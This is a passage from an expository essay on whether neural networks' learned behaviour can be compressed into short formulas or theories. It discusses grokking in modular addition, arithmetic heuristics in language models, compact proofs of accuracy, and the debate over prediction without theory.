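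The two approaches can be combined. A language model could search for a program that matches a trained network's outputs instead of noisy data, much as Agrawal and colleagues compared their model of moral choices with a network's predictions. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* describes SPICE, a method that fits recurrent networks to behaviour as a step towards short equations. Kasenberg and colleagues used a network as a benchmark to measure how much of the behaviour a program had yet to predict.

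AlphaEvolve can also use a language model as part of the scorer, to grade qualities such as simplicity that are hard to define in code. This extends the search to problems without an exact score. However, a search that tries thousands of programs and keeps the highest scorers will also keep those that score well only because the language model graded them incorrectly.

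## Learned structure with no short form, and whether prediction without theory is science

A search for a formula or program can fail because the search was too weak, or because the network has learned something with no short description. The transformers that Huang and colleagues couldn't decompile may include both cases. Better software would help only where a short description exists.

### Measuring compressibility

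Something is compressible if it has a description much shorter than writing it out in full. For example, addition modulo 113 is addition on a dial numbered 0 to 112, where 0 comes after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A table of all the answers has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits. The Python expression `(a+b)%113` gives the same answers in nine characters, or 72 bits.

Measurements contain noise, so a description that reproduces them exactly has to include the model's errors:

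description length = bits for the model + bits for its errors

Suppose the physicist's thousand pendulum timings take 10 bits each, or 10,000 bits in all. If a formula narrows each timing to eight possible values, the errors take 3 bits each. If the formula itself takes 50 bits, the total is 3,050 bits. A longer formula lowers the total only if it saves more bits on the errors than it adds in length.

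A curve of error against formula size gives more detail than this single total. For the four pendulums in the earlier table, the error drops to zero at six nodes, so that is an obvious place to stop. The decision trees that approximated a diagonal line have no such point, because their error falls only gradually as they grow. The curve also depends on the description language. A soft tree needs only one split for the same line because it can subtract.

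The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No general procedure can compute this length, so a failed search usually leaves open whether a short program exists.

### Almost no function has a short program

A counting argument suggests that functions with short descriptions should be very rare. A function that takes n bits and returns yes or no has 2ⁿ possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. With seven bits, there are 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

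A program is also a string of bits. The number of strings shorter than k bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1

so fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ functions can have a program shorter than 100 bits. That is less than one in 268 million of the functions of seven bits, even though 100 bits is not much shorter than the full table of 128. The share shrinks rapidly as n grows. A function picked at random almost certainly has no description much shorter than its table.

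But the functions networks learn are far from random. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions agree with any set of 64 training answers, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. The networks did much better than chance when the true function was simple.

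To find out why, Mingard and colleagues gave untrained networks random weights and recorded which functions they computed. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. The number of functions grows roughly as 2^K, but the probability that a random network computes any particular one falls roughly as 2^(−K). The two effects cancel, so an untrained network is about as likely to compute some simple function as some complex one.

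They then weakened this preference by starting with larger random weights. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but that wasn't enough to offset how quickly the number of functions grows with complexity. The altered network did much worse on simple targets, and both networks did badly on very complex ones. This is good evidence that success on new inputs depends on a strong preference for compressible functions, though the detailed measurements come from very small problems.

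A compressible function can still be unreadable. For example, the table for a function of 30 bits has about a billion entries, and a million-bit program would compress it a thousandfold but still fill about fifty pages. A simple description can also be a bad sign. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if researchers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a simple solution probably relies on superficial features of the data. Such a solution can pass tests on held-out data but fail when conditions change slightly.

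### How a network adds on a dial

Addition modulo 113 is also the best-known case of researchers finding a short method inside a trained network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon memorised those sums but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues found that by then it was using trigonometry to calculate the answers instead of recalling memorised ones.

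The method treats each number as an angle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/113, so that the number a becomes the angle wa. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle and combines those for a and b using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is approximately a weighted sum of

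cos(w(a + b − c))

over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the total is 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for this wrong one.

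This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The remaining 5% seems to have been mostly noise, because the formula's error on the task was a fifth of the network's. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network worse, while removing everything else made it better, so the network relies on these five.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the earlier explanation described what the MLP layer computes but not how, and sets out to supply the missing part with a formal proof. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), other researchers found that changing the training settings could lead networks to learn a different mechanism for the same task.

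Multiplication modulo a prime shows how a short method can escape notice. Researchers who looked for frequencies in networks trained on it found that the networks used all of them, which suggested a much less readable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of variables. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 has a position in that list. Multiplying 5 by 6 then means adding their positions, 5 and 3. The sum is 8, which corresponds to position 2 because the list repeats after six entries. The number there is 2, which is also the remainder when 30 is divided by 7. In terms of these positions, the network used only a few frequencies, and its method was again addition on a dial.

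### Arithmetic from thousands of small rules

Ordinary arithmetic in language models looks less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the second half of Llama3-8B's layers, about 200 MLP units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce the answers. Each unit tends to respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to two equal numbers. No single unit picks out 158, but the units' small contributions together make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

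The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to at least one pattern. A match required an overlap of only about 60%. Switching off all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Many answers stayed correct, which fits the idea that the rules overlap. More rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the rules added slightly less to the right answer's score.

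A table of all sums of two whole numbers with a total of at most 1,000 has 501,501 entries, so a few thousand rules compress it a great deal. But the rules don't combine into a short formula like a + b, and accuracy falls gradually as rules are removed. This may be why Tan and colleagues' formula search did so poorly on a small Llama model's arithmetic.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose a shorter description of much the same models. They found that a model's internal representation of a number a is close to a weighted combination of nine quantities: a, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix because it circles while moving along a line. On their account, a model adds two numbers by rotating these sine and cosine pairs, as the small transformer did.

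Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account by replacing a model's representation of a number with the nine-part helix fit and measuring how much this raised the score of the right answer. The fit raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original activations and 6.13 for nine general-purpose components chosen by PCA. However, the helix fit did worse than PCA on three of five other numerical tasks. They also could not isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. Their short description is therefore more complete for how the models store numbers than for how they add them.

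*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes researchers as divided into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one, but both may be describing the same units. A unit that is active whenever the answer ends in 8 follows a wave with a period of 10. Another, active for answers between 150 and 159, supplies the approximate size, and together they determine 158. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) supports this reading by reporting that a small share of a Llama model's units handle addition and that these units fall into groups by period. It is still unclear whether one short formula also gives the strengths of all these units. In one model, formulas based on the helix preserved roughly 75% of the performance that the most important units provided.

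The rules seem to be reusable. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use a shared core of units for arithmetic written in symbols, in Python or as word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these units' activity from the success to the failure corrected over 97% of additions and subtractions. But these units are late in the model and may only carry the finished answer, which weakens the evidence for a shared method.

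### Short proofs and weak guarantees

An explanation that leaves something out may be good enough for a reader, but the omission is a problem when someone needs a guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this problem in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, then tried to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy.

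The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (almost 17 million) inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works, but it would take impossibly long for a larger network.

A shorter proof has to use facts about how the network works. These networks give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copy what they attend to. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a network gives the right answer on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it also does so on the sequences made from the same numbers. That leaves far fewer cases to check. A still shorter proof replaces parts of the network with simple trends, such as "larger numbers get more attention", and assumes the worst case for whatever the trends leave out.

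| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Replace parts with simple trends | 2 million | 70.2% |

Every row uses the same networks, which are right 99.92% of the time on average. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs leave out more of what the networks do. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher when the simplified version was closer to the real network.

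Small unexplained errors cause most of the trouble. Suppose a calculation contains 100 of them, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, the total error is typically about 0.1, but if they all have the same sign, it is 1. A proof has to allow for 1 unless it includes a reason why the errors cancel. When Gross and colleagues simplified several tables of weights that the network multiplies together, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up.

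Compact proofs can also test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to compare rival accounts of the same networks, and its own account gave shorter proofs of better guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends provable guarantees to circuits in image networks, but the guarantees cover only a chosen region of inputs. Gross and colleagues studied a single layer of attention with no MLP, so their results don't show how the computation required grows in a large model.

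### How much a theory leaves out

A scientist with a short theory also needs to know how much better a long one could do. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define completeness as the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) writes it as

completeness = (e_naive − e_theory) / (e_naive − e_best)

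where e_naive is the error of a simple guess, e_theory is the error of the theory and e_best is the lowest error anyone could achieve with the same inputs. The last of these is seldom zero, because people and nature vary in ways the inputs don't capture.

Suppose volunteers try to write down random coin flips, and researchers predict each flip from the ones before. If the naive error is 0.250, the theory's is 0.247 and the best possible is 0.230, then the theory's completeness is its reduction in error divided by the largest possible reduction, which is 0.003/0.020, or 15%. In a real study of this kind, *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2017) found that existing behavioural models captured roughly 15% of the predictable variation.

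The cloud-cover formula of Grundner and colleagues did much better. It had an R² of 0.94, compared with 0.962 for a network with the same five inputs. When errors are squared and the naive guess is a constant, completeness is the ratio of these values, so the formula captured about 98% of what the network could predict. The true figure may be lower, since a better network might predict more.

A low score for a short theory can mean that a better one has yet to be found. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a network with 13,451 parameters to predict where aftershocks follow large earthquakes. It had an AUC of 0.849, compared with 0.583 for a standard physical criterion. Since guessing scores 0.5, the criterion achieved only about a quarter of the network's improvement over guessing. A year later Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network using a single unit with two parameters,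 which showed that the pattern it had learned did not require a large model.

Completeness doesn't measure whether a theory uses the right inputs. A theory of share prices could capture everything its inputs can predict and still predict badly, in which case researchers need new variables. If the score is low, they should look for a better theory using the variables they have. A theory can also score well just because it is flexible enough to fit anything, so *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* recommends measuring how many possible patterns the theory rules out. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that the original measure considers only the best-fitting version of a theory, and proposes one that also lowers a theory's score when other versions of it fit badly.

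### The case for prediction without theory

If a short theory captures only 15% of a pattern and a network captures the rest, scientists have to decide whether the network counts as science. Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that they should take such models seriously. Most statisticians, he wrote, assume that a simple formula produced the data, fit its constants and draw conclusions about nature, but if the formula fits badly, those conclusions describe the formula rather than nature.

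In one of Breiman's examples, the task was to predict which of 155 hepatitis patients survived. A standard regression misclassified 17.4% of them, and a random forest misclassified 12.3%. The two methods also disagreed about which measurements mattered most, and Breiman trusted the more accurate one. His argument is hard to dismiss because he shared his opponents' goal of learning about nature.

Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, went much further in *The End of Theory* (2008), claiming that with enough data, science can rely on correlation and advance without models. He attributed a similar remark to Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, who replied that he had never said it and disagreed with it. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), Norvig argues that a model with billions of parameters can be scientific, and that some subjects may be too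 irregular for short rules.

Norvig's example is the spelling rule "i before e, except after c". In a huge collection of English text, "i before e" alone was right about 79% of the time. Adding the exception lowered the accuracy to about 75%, because of words like "science", "society" and "species". A large table of letter sequences would be far more accurate, but nobody could memorise it. On this view, the short rule is popular because people can remember it, and an accurate description of English spelling need not be short.

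Protein folding is the strongest example since then. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had tried for half a century to predict the shape from the chain. In a blind competition in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 typically predicted the position of a protein's backbone to within about one ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom. The next best method's error was almost three times as large. Biologists now use AlphaFold 2's predictions routinely, but nobody has extracted a short law of folding from it.

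Weather forecasting is a different case because physicists already know the main equations. Remi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2023 that GraphCast, a graph network trained on decades of past weather with no explicit equations of motion, beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. It made a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

### The replies

Noam Chomsky objected to this idea of success at a 2011 MIT symposium. He said it counts a model as successful if it approximates unanalysed data, a standard he considered new in the history of science. With enough footage of what happens outside a window, someone could predict the next scene fairly well without learning any physics. Physicists instead build artificial situations, such as a ball rolling down a smooth slope, in which one cause acts almost alone.

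In a 2023 essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, Chomsky added that a theory should also say what can't happen. They claimed that language models learn humanly impossible languages just as easily as humanly possible ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) and found that small GPT-2 models learned artificial languages, such as English with its words shuffled, less well than English. This undermines the claim about language models, but the general problem remains, because a network can predict what usually happens without learning the law, as the orbit-predicting transformer did.

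Anderson's version of the argument fared worst. Google Flu Trends estimated the spread of influenza from people's searches, and for a while it seemed to work. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that its estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The correlations between searches and illness had shifted, partly because Google kept changing its search engine, and the system had no theory that would have let anyone anticipate the shift.

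Weather networks also depend on theory. GraphCast learned from ERA5, a dataset whose makers use a physical model to fill in the weather between observations. It is also unclear how well GraphCast can forecast weather unlike what it was trained on. Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed all strong hurricanes from the training data of another weather network, FourCastNet, and found that it then failed to forecast the strongest ones. But when they removed strong hurricanes from only one ocean basin, the network could apply what it had learned from the other basins. It had therefore learned something general about hurricanes, though not how to extrapolate from weak ones to strong ones.

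Henk de Regt, in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that is intelligible to them. His test of intelligibility is whether they can see roughly what follows from the theory without doing the full calculation. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure. Nobody can do this with AlphaFold's weights, even though AlphaFold predicts protein structures successfully. A correct formula with 200 terms might also fail this test.

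Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the main obstacle to understanding is usually a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, not the model's complexity. A network that detects skin cancer in photographs may be as opaque as one that claims to detect sexual orientation from faces. The first can still help doctors understand the disease because they have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, while the second has no comparable support. This explains why opaque models vary so much in scientific value, but a doctor who knows that appearance matters may still not know which features the network uses.

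Eamon Duede, in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), argues that opacity does little harm when a network is only a source of ideas that scientists justify by other means. The theorem about knots is a clear example, since its proof doesn't depend on the network. The argument doesn't cover a biologist who uses a protein shape predicted by AlphaFold without checking it, because the prediction is then the evidence.

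### What a short theory is needed for

Much of the disagreement comes from treating prediction, control, explanation and justification as one goal. Prediction under familiar conditions doesn't need a short theory, as AlphaFold and GraphCast show. A short theory often helps under new conditions, but only if it is right, and the Titius–Bode rule failed to predict Neptune's distance from the Sun.

Control requires causal knowledge, which means knowing what will happen if someone intervenes. The pneumonia model's predictions about patients with asthma were correct but did not show this. Causal knowledge doesn't have to be short or even theoretical. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works. Trials can show that a treatment helps without showing why, though each trial covers only the treatments and patients in it.

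The case for needing something short is strongest for explanation, because people have to be able to reason with it. But the short part doesn't have to replace the whole network. Kasenberg and colleagues, for example, found a new effect of past rewards through their readable programs, even though their long programs predicted better. A short theory with known completeness, alongside a network that predicts the rest, is a respectable scientific result, as long as nobody presents the theory as the whole pattern.

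The evidence needed to trust a model depends on which inputs the user wants to be sure about. Blind tests like the one AlphaFold passed can justify trusting an opaque model on similar cases, but they can't cover every possible input. Being sure about every input requires checking them all or proving something about the model. In Gross and colleagues' experiments, even for a network that picks the largest of four numbers, the guaranteed accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points when the proof relied on a short but incomplete account of the network.
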